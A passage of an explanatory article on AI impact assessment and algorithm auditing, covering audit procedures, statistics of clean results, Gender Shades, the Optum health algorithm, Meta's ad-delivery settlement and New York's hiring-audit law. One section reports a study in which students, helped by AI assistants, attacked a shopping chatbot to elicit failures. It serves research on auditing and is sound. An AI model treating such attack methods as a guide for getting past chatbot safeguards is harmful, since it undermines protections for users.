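Nobody checked how likely the harms were. The stories were deliberately dramatic, and raters judged 89% of them relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain stories. A developer might therefore work on preventing a freak accident and miss a common problem, such as how the screener treats career breaks. Participants also thought aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone at work.

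Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, which is the fourth step. Nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen plain stories reported a specific change. This is encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to answer, and the researchers relied entirely on what participants told them. The study didn't measure the fifth step, whether anyone affected by these products was better off.

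#### AI help for teams

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied groups instead of individuals. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, who played developers assessing either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, group similar ideas and look up past incidents. Each team listed benefits, risks and mitigations, and five raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored each entry.

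| Entries listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

Teams with AI listed 48% more entries for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney system (the paper's text gives the second figure as 22%, which doesn't match its own counts). Most of the additional entries were benefits and mitigations. They listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system, and these figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants to find more harms.

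For the chatbot, raters also found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, scoring them 3.86 out of 5 on average, against 3.56. For the kidney system, the scores were almost the same, at 3.70 and 3.65. The assistant may help less where an assessment needs specialist knowledge, which is often where mistakes are most dangerous. The researchers also noticed that people came up with more of the long-term, society-wide risks, while the AI mostly suggested limitations of the model.

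These comparisons depend on very few teams. Three chatbot teams had the assistant and three didn't, while two kidney-system teams had it and two didn't. One unusually talkative team could account for much of a difference in the totals. Hundreds of ratings don't solve this, because ideas from the same team tend to resemble one another. The participants also had no product to change, so the comparisons don't show whether a company would carry out the mitigations they proposed.

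The study's results on attitudes are a reason for caution. All participants assessed the same chatbot, but those who had used the AI assistant felt less anxious about the chatbot afterwards than the others (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and were more comfortable recommending it to friends and family (2.74 against 1.97). The researchers treat lower anxiety as an improvement, and it may be one if it helps a team deal with a long list of risks. But a team could also feel reassured because it has written down many mitigations that nobody has yet built. One participant reported that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, as it often is before a launch.

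## How an algorithm audit is carried out

Toolkits and templates cover only part of an audit. Auditors must also choose what to examine and which criteria to use, get access, collect data, test the system, judge the results, report them, and check later whether anyone fixed the problems. A mistake at any of these stages can cause the audit to miss a bad system's problems.

### An internal audit, step by step

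*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. Suppose the developer had used it before selling the screener to the hospital.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors read the plans for the product and ask the company to confirm which ethical principles it has promised to follow. They write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use, with the review drawing on independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They hardly examine the software at this stage. For the screener, they would ask what happens to a good nurse whom the model rejects.

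In the second stage, mapping, the auditors record who built which part, draw how the parts fit together and interview the engineers. Decisions that look sensible separately can combine badly, for example if one engineer picks the training data and another designs the score without knowing what the data left out. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. They use this list to decide what to test first.

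Next the auditors collect documents, such as the model card and a datasheet describing where the training data came from. If a document is missing, they can make the product team write it. Raji and colleagues give the example of a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the booth on older faces.

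In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they listed. They could take a strong application, add a three-year career break and see how far the score drops. They then rate each risk by how often the failure occurred in testing and how severe it would be.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles. They agree on a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems, then write a report and file the supporting documents. For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. An audit of a second example, software that screens reports of child abuse, might lead the company to cancel the project, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

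Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure whether the procedure helped anyone. The procedure's main advantage is that a company can redesign or drop a product before it refuses any nurses.

The criteria are a weak point. An auditor can't determine from a principle such as "justice" whether it is acceptable to reject 14% of suitable applicants with career breaks and 8% of other suitable applicants. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal is close enough, and suggest setting thresholds as safety engineers do, but they don't propose specific ones. Auditors who pick the threshold after seeing the results can pick one that the product passes, and internal auditors work for the same company as the people who want to launch it.

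The procedure also has no separate stage for a follow-up audit. A useful follow-up needs both the original tests and new ones. If the developer retrained the screener on the auditors' test applications, the screener could pass all of them the second time and still reject nurses with similar applications.

### What each form of access can show

Raji and colleagues argue that outside auditors are at a disadvantage because they can see only a model's outputs, while companies often protect the training data as a trade secret. In practice, auditors' access varies considerably, and each kind of access suits different questions.

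| Access | What auditors can establish | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries, through a website or programming interface | How the system responds to inputs they choose | How often real users send such inputs, or why the system responds as it does |
| Test accounts with invented users | Whether changing one trait changes the treatment | Whether real people with longer histories get the same treatment |
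| Data donated by users | What some real people received | What happened to people who didn't volunteer |
| Internal records | How many people a decision affected, who chose the settings, what staff knew | Anything staff didn't record or didn't hand over |
| Model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output | How the model behaves in any number of tests, without the company's filters | How the finished product behaves, or what people do with its output |

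Outside researchers could send the hospital 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair has a career break. If only the application without the break gets an interview in 30 pairs, and only the one with the break gets an interview in two, the break is almost certainly the reason. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or a recruiter was responsible, or how many real nurses lose out. Nurses could donate their refusal emails, but the angriest would be most likely to do so, which would skew the sample.

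Auditors could get the missing numbers from the hospital's records. With the model's weights, they could also rescore every application at any cut-off, but they would need the records to learn that the hospital had raised the cut-off to 65.

A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues called inside access "a trap", because the view from inside can be very limited, and preferred to analyse outputs from outside. Other auditors complained that companies make them disclose their intentions before granting access, which gives the companies time to prepare.

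Collecting data without a platform's permission carries legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Facebook first suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, required this, but backtracked after the regulator called that inaccurate.

### The tools auditors have and lack

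The table below breaks down the 390 tools in Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue by purpose. Their abstract gives a total of 435. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that also draws on 35 interviews, puts the total at over 400, so 435 is probably the final count.

| Purpose | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | The AI Incident Database |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | Model cards |
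| Getting access through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The rows add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools have more than one purpose. The largest row's 184 entries include 75 statements of principles and similar documents. The survey covered only publicly listed tools, so it will have missed much of what companies use internally.

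Some of the most time-consuming work has no dedicated tools. A government auditor said that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns in a data set meant and how to combine them, but the survey found no tools designed for this. Auditors who collect data from websites usually have to write their own software, which breaks whenever the site changes. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* reports that even the evaluation tools often work in only one language.

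### What a clean result proves

Suppose auditors run 3,000 randomly chosen tests and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To get 95% confidence, they find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If auditors run 3,000 tests and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. They can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

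At a failure rate of 0.1%, ten million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to ten failures would take about 3 million tests with no failures. Even if the system fails once in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times in ten million, about 74% of audits this size would find no failures.

The upper limit on the possible failure rate is much higher for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applications came from disabled people, finding no failures among them would only show that their failure rate is below about 5%.

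The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures. The limit applies only to inputs like those they tested. Three thousand tests in English without a failure don't show how often a system fails on applications in Polish, or whether a persistent user could find a request that gets past a chatbot's safeguards.

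For that reason, auditors also attack systems. An attack can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because the attacker chose an input likely to cause it.

### Using AI to find more failures

Thinking up attacks is hard, and AI can help. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done this, to attack a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, and about half started with the assistants. One assistant suggested attacks, such as asking which supplements could replace a mother's unaffordable medication. Another flagged possible failures, and the third drafted a report.

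| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts by all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Types of attack tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The gain was large but uneven. Thirty students did better with AI, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without it. AI didn't widen the range of attacks the group tried, because the students had between them tried every type without it.

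Some of the increase may come from more generous judging, since the students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked after the AI had already assessed it. The AI flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, but the students counted only 51 as successes. Still, they chose the same category of failure as the AI for 96% of the flagged attempts and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. They also rated 133 attempts high or critical, more than twice as many as they counted as successes, which suggests that they often copied the AI's rating. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until someone does that, it's unclear how much better the attacks were.

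Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't mean that anyone suffered less harm. The researchers had built the chatbot for the experiment, so no shopper was at risk from it, and the study didn't test any repairs. The 51 successes could be 51 separate weaknesses or five weaknesses found about ten times each. If a company's engineers can fix ten problems a month, a list of forty helps only if it leads them to fix more serious problems than they otherwise would, and inflated severity ratings make those problems harder to identify.

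Four professionals who evaluate AI systems in online retail then reviewed the students' results. One wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair, to check whether the repair had worked. The record therefore has to include the chatbot's version and the whole conversation, not just a summary. The professionals also wanted to evaluate the AI assistants themselves, because an assistant that uses outdated attacks could make a chatbot look safer than it is.

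### Errors in the audit's own software

Auditors' software can produce a clean result by mistake. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of error they found in their own work. To check whether five safety benchmarks measure what their designers intended, they edited the questions and measured how two small language models' scores changed. Scores should often change when a question's meaning changes, but not when only its formatting does.

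One of the edits changed the labels on the answer options, but the code that assembled the final question did not use the new labels. As a result, every edited question in two benchmarks was identical to the original. The scores would have matched, and a reader would have concluded that formatting made no difference.

In another case, a program that extracted answers from one model's text could read only 44% of them and marked the other 56% wrong. The researchers also introduced a new error while fixing an old one. Their new scoring code checked only the words with the highest probabilities, and when the possible answers weren't among them, it reported that every formatting and wording change had exactly zero effect. They noticed only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

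The fourth error was treating the original and edited questions as unrelated, which made the margins of error too wide. The fifth was in interpreting the score for BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias. A fair model should give the same answers when a question mentions a different group, but the researchers' measure gave a low score when the answers stayed the same. A low score could therefore mean a bad benchmark or a fair model.

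This was one team's code, so it can't show how common such errors are. But none of them would have been visible in the published figures, and a hiring audit could fail in the same way. If auditors add career breaks to a field the screener never reads, they will report that breaks make no difference. Li and colleagues propose six checks, including confirming that edits reach the model and reporting how many answers the software could read. Auditors could also run their tests on a screener rigged to reject everyone with a career break, since an audit that misses this bias isn't working.

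### DNA software that met the standard

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* bases its warning about poorly designed standards on tests of STRmix, a program that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA from crime scenes. A sample often contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and the program calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of it if the suspect didn't

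A ratio well above 1 is evidence against the suspect. STRmix's creators said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

Each laboratory has to test the program before using it in real cases, and a standard published in 2020, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. Researchers compared the standard with the five audit reports they could find in a public repository, which came from four laboratories. All five reports complied with a permissive reading of the standard, but the testing had serious gaps.

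When two of the laboratories tested the program's accuracy, they gave it the true number of contributors to each sample. Analysts in real cases have to estimate that number, and they often get it wrong. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the program then missed some people whose DNA was present.

The reports also generally lacked a clear pass mark. Maryland's laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected" after finding that it wrongly pointed to people up to 1.3% of the time and wrongly excluded them up to 16% of the time. A New York report said that results wrongly pointing to someone were "not a failure of STRmix".

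None of the laboratories justified its sample sizes. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, and New York tested 40 in its later audit. Even if the program had handled every mixture correctly, the zero-failure calculation would allow a failure rate of up to 16% for Maryland and 7% for New York.

The most important gap is that no laboratory used the errors it found to limit the kinds of DNA sample on which analysts may use the program. Such limits can protect defendants. In the federal cases *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded the program's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. If a laboratory sets no range, the defence can't argue that a sample falls outside it. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with standards, including the ASB standard, as a reason to admit the evidence.

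The study doesn't show that anyone went to prison because of a poor audit. The standard also can't have caused most of the gaps, because three of the five reports were older than it and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. But it would have allowed them, because it doesn't define what laboratories must do to "address" accuracy or "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, or which studies are "sufficient". A stricter reader of those terms might have failed some of the reports. The study covered only five reports, though 91 American laboratories use the program, and two of its five researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software.

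The standard could close the main gaps while letting each laboratory set its own limits. It could require laboratories to write down, before testing, which kinds of sample they plan to analyse and what error rate they will accept, and then to stop using the program on any kind of sample for which its error rate is higher.

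## Public audits of named products

Outside auditors often rely on publicity to get a product fixed. Two of the best-known public audits examined software that analyses faces and an algorithm that chooses patients for extra medical care. A third case, about Facebook's delivery of housing ads, began with press reports and ended in a federal lawsuit. In all three, the company built or tested a version that did better on a measure of bias, but there is much less evidence that anyone was better off as a result.

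### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. Each product classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. In some common sets of test photographs, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so a product could score well and still fail on those faces. They put together 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 46% of the politicians had darker skin, and 45% were women.

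"Gender Shades" reported the error rates of gender classification software for each combination of skin type and gender. An average for all women would have hidden the difference between lighter-skinned women, whom the software usually classified correctly, and darker-skinned women, whom it often misclassified as men.

Gender Shades tested facial analysis products from three companies in May 2017. Its researchers sent the companies the results that December, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. Security researchers similarly tell a company about a software flaw before publishing it, so that the company has time to fix it. Naming three competitors at once also put pressure on each of them, because a company that did nothing would look worse if the others improved.

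In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through new versions of the three companies' products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported large improvements at the three original companies.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
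|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |

These results are for software that is long out of date. At the time, they answered the suggestion that dark skin is simply harder to photograph well. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Buolamwini pointed out that the improvements ruled out physics as the main cause.

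### Whether the audit caused the improvement

A difference-in-differences calculation using Amazon and Kairos as the comparison group isn't possible, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% in 2018. It might have been the same in 2017, or it might have been 50%, in which case it fell by 19 points without any public audit, about as much as Microsoft's.

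Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and may have started working on it before the second test.

Other evidence also suggests that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and Microsoft described changing its training data and testing. The error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, too much to plausibly attribute to chance. The benchmark included about 270 of these women, so chance might shift an error rate by about three points.

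The timing is harder to interpret. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions within a day of each other, about six months after receiving the results. IBM took only 66 days, so its engineers may already have been working on an update. The audit probably deserves some credit, at least at the two companies that cited it, but nobody can say how much.

The companies might also have improved more on this benchmark than on faces in general. They didn't have the photographs, but the 2018 paper gave enough detail for them to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM counted only the guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence.

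A wrong guess about gender is also a proxy for the more serious harms of face recognition, such as the arrest of an innocent person. Police use different software, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Three companies' improvements in guessing gender did not fix this disparity.

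IBM attempted a remedy by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but created a new problem by not asking the people in them for permission.

In June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it, and in 2022 said it would retire the feature that guessed gender. These decisions probably mattered more to people at risk of wrongful arrest than the accuracy gains did, although police could still buy from other companies. Campaigners had been citing the audit for two years by June 2020, but the protests were the more immediate cause.

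### The health-cost algorithm

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the hospital they studied, patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the middle of the range.

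Unlike the *Gender Shades* auditors, the researchers had the hospital's internal records. They could compare the software's scores with the actual illnesses and medical bills of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

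The cause was that the developer had trained the software to predict each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an engineer who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Testing the nursing screener against recruiters' past decisions has the same weakness.

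The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not name the manufacturer in the paper, but reporters soon identified it as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. The researchers had contacted Optum before publication, and the company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

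The company and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

1 − 7,758 ÷ 48,772 = 0.84, a reduction of 84%

This is a strong result for a test on past records. The new scores matched Black patients' illnesses much more closely, but that doesn't mean 84% of the harm disappeared. For patients to benefit, the company had to sell the new version, hospitals had to switch to it, more of the sickest Black patients had to get a place in the programme, and the programme had to help them. The researchers said they were continuing to work with the company on a better product. No published study appears to have followed these later steps, so it isn't known whether any patient's care changed.

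Hospitals already record who enrols in these programmes, so they could fairly easily compare the illnesses of Black and white patients who enrolled before and after a change of software.

### Facebook's housing ads

People can miss out on a flat because they never saw it advertised. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on the potential for discrimination in Facebook's advertising, and the company quickly promised a system to catch and review discriminatory ads. Academic researchers later showed that the problem went beyond advertisers' choices. They ran pairs of ads with identical, neutral targeting and found that Facebook's own software showed the two ads in a pair to different proportions of men and women, and of Black and white users.

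In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled and, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, gave up one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

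#### How the system works

The system compares two groups. One is the eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's criteria, with each person weighted by how many ads they see. The other is the audience that actually gets the ad. For each ad, Meta calculates a variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of ad's views|

If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of an ad's views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the views from women to men to close the gap. Meta does the same calculation for race, which it estimates from users' surnames and where they live.

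Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an automated auction between advertisers. When an ad has reached too few men, a Meta system can raise the ad's bids for users it would otherwise reach too rarely and lower them for others. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice-president for civil rights, announced the system's launch for housing ads in January 2023 and its extension to job and credit ads in the United States that October.

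The settlement's targets set the percentage of housing ads whose variance must fall below a threshold. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. The figures below, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), cover ads with more than 1,000 views from May to August 2024.

| Variance | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
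| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the separate targets for ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this provides limited assurance because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested the process for errors using invented data, and concluded that problems such as small samples and users with no known location were too minor to change the result. It didn't place any ads itself and received no information about ad costs.

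#### An independent test

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch on Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, targeting audiences the researchers had drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

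The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The gender results changed less because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

These figures are partly circular. The researchers couldn't see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average of the ads that had the system switched on, and those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The results still show that the system made very different ads reach a similar mix of people, which was much of its purpose.

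On average, switching the system on also shrank an ad's audience by 9.8% and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. Suppose a housing ad would normally reach 600 women and 400 men. If the system cuts the total to 902 and splits it evenly, the ad reaches 451 of each, which is 51 more men and 149 fewer women. If the ad would normally have reached 520 women and 480 men, fewer of both would see it. With a 9.8% cut and an even split, the smaller group gains only if it started with less than about 45% of the audience.

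Researchers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Imana and colleagues tested six pairs of hair-care ads for this and found that both groups saw less of the ad in four of the pairs. This loss is avoidable. When they split the $20 budget equally between four separate ads, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers seldom know their audience's race, so Meta would probably have to split the budget for them.

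The settlement's variance measure is also based on views instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. An ad with a thousand views also counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, the researchers calculated that exempting the largest 19%, as the race target would allow, would leave 79% of all views uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta was doing this, but Guidehouse wasn't checking for it.

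Job and credit ads did worse, even though Meta had said it was using the same system for them. The researchers tested this with the hair-care ad:

| How the researchers labelled the ad | Black share of views |
|---|---|
| No special label | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The test used one ad with three repetitions. But the system worked well where a court could enforce a target and barely worked where Meta had adopted it voluntarily, which suggests that the target mattered.

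The lawsuit alleged discrimination on seven grounds, including disability, religion and national origin. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the system covers only race and gender, and doesn't protect people discriminated against for a combination of the two. The settlement was also temporary. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

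Data on who sees a housing ad is closer to a measure of real harm than a benchmark score is, because some of those people may be looking for a home. But nobody has measured whether more Black families or more women found housing. If the independent test is representative, housing ads became more evenly distributed but somewhat scarcer, so the people who had been shown fewer ads could be better or worse off overall.

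### Which audits lead to change

These three cases are famous partly because action followed, so they are a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. In *AI auditing*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, and that academic audits do so less often than audits by several other groups.

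| Auditor | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | New rules, lawsuits, changes to systems | The end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Campaign groups | Court orders, suspensions, bans | An injunction against an algorithm's cuts to disabled people's support in Idaho |
| Government | Fines, standards | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok over children's data |
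| Academics | Often unclear, occasionally changes to systems | *Gender Shades* |
| Law firms | Depends on whom the firm works for | The reversal of a British exam-grading algorithm |
| Consultants | Mostly unclear | The audit of HireVue's hiring software |

The Idaho case is probably the table's best evidence of reduced harm, because the court stopped cuts to assistance that particular people relied on, and the effect was clear without a benchmark.

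The HireVue audit was much less effective. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates, hired the firm ORCAA to examine one of its tests for people early in their careers. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* describes how HireVue then announced that its software worked "as advertised", and critics accused it of using a narrow audit for publicity. HireVue replied that it had published the report and made the scope clear. It stopped analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

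According to Birhane and colleagues, effective auditors name a particular target and make specific demands, so that the company knows what to do and campaigners know what to ask for. They also work with the people the system affects and put effort into the stages after the test, such as publicity, legal action and organising. Academics tend to stop at the measurement, and only 14% of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues give less weight to whether an audit happened before or after launch, or whether the auditor was an insider.

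Publicity works better for some subjects than others. Raji told The Markup that people can look at photographs of faces and understand the error rates, but may find it harder to relate to bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates. "It's a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry," she said.

*Gender Shades* fits this account well. The health-cost study also examined a specific product and identified a specific repair, but it doesn't fit well because its researchers didn't name the manufacturer and had its cooperation. Six years of publicity led to promises and partial changes from Meta, but it took a lawsuit to get a numerical target.

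The review can't show that these features cause the results. Its researchers measured impact by looking for changes documented in audit reports and news stories, and they deliberately counted many kinds of change, including media coverage of an overlooked harm. This standard favors journalists, who produce media coverage and often report on what their own investigations achieved. A consultant who persuades a client to drop a bad product may be forbidden by contract to tell anyone, so the review could miss that result.

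The choice of organisations creates another bias. Outside academia, the review covered mainly prominent examples, and an organisation such as ProPublica is prominent partly because its investigations have had results. A fair estimate of how often journalists' audits work would have to include little-known ones too. The review doesn't estimate a success rate for any type of auditor or address what would have happened to each system without the audit.

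Researchers could directly test the effect of naming companies. A team that had found similar faults in 40 companies' products could tell all the companies privately, publish the names of a randomly chosen 20, and test all 40 again six months later before publishing the other names. The delay would leave some users without a warning for half a year, which would be easier to justify for software that guesses people's gender from a photograph than for a medical product. The 2018 follow-up would have been far more informative if Amazon and Kairos had been in such a group from the start.

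## Bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software to get an independent bias audit of it every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate such audits for commercial products. New York is therefore the obvious place to look for evidence on whether compulsory audits make hiring fairer.

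### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers private employers, employment agencies and city agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and wrote the detailed rules. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions people reached in other ways.

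If the hospital were in New York, the law would probably cover its screener, because the hospital rejects everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications. But the hospital could argue that the law no longer applied if it had recruiters glance at every application and called the score one factor among several.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor review it at least once a year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page specifies 10 business days' notice. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation.

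The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the share of each group selected. If the tool only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

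Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can defend a test with a low ratio by showing that the test measures something the job needs, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that a test is lawful.

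Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum. If a tool selected Black applicants at a third of the rate for White applicants, the employer would satisfy the law by publishing a ratio of 0.33 and giving the required notices. The employer might still lose a discrimination case if someone brought one.

The median method can hide a problem that the selection method would reveal. The hospital's ratio at its cut-off is 0.70. Only 24% of all applicants score that high, so the median is well below the cut-off. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 men and 980 of the 2,000 women score above the median. The rates are then 52% and 49%, and an auditor who treated the screener as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.94, even though women would still be selected for interviews at 0.70 times the men's rate.

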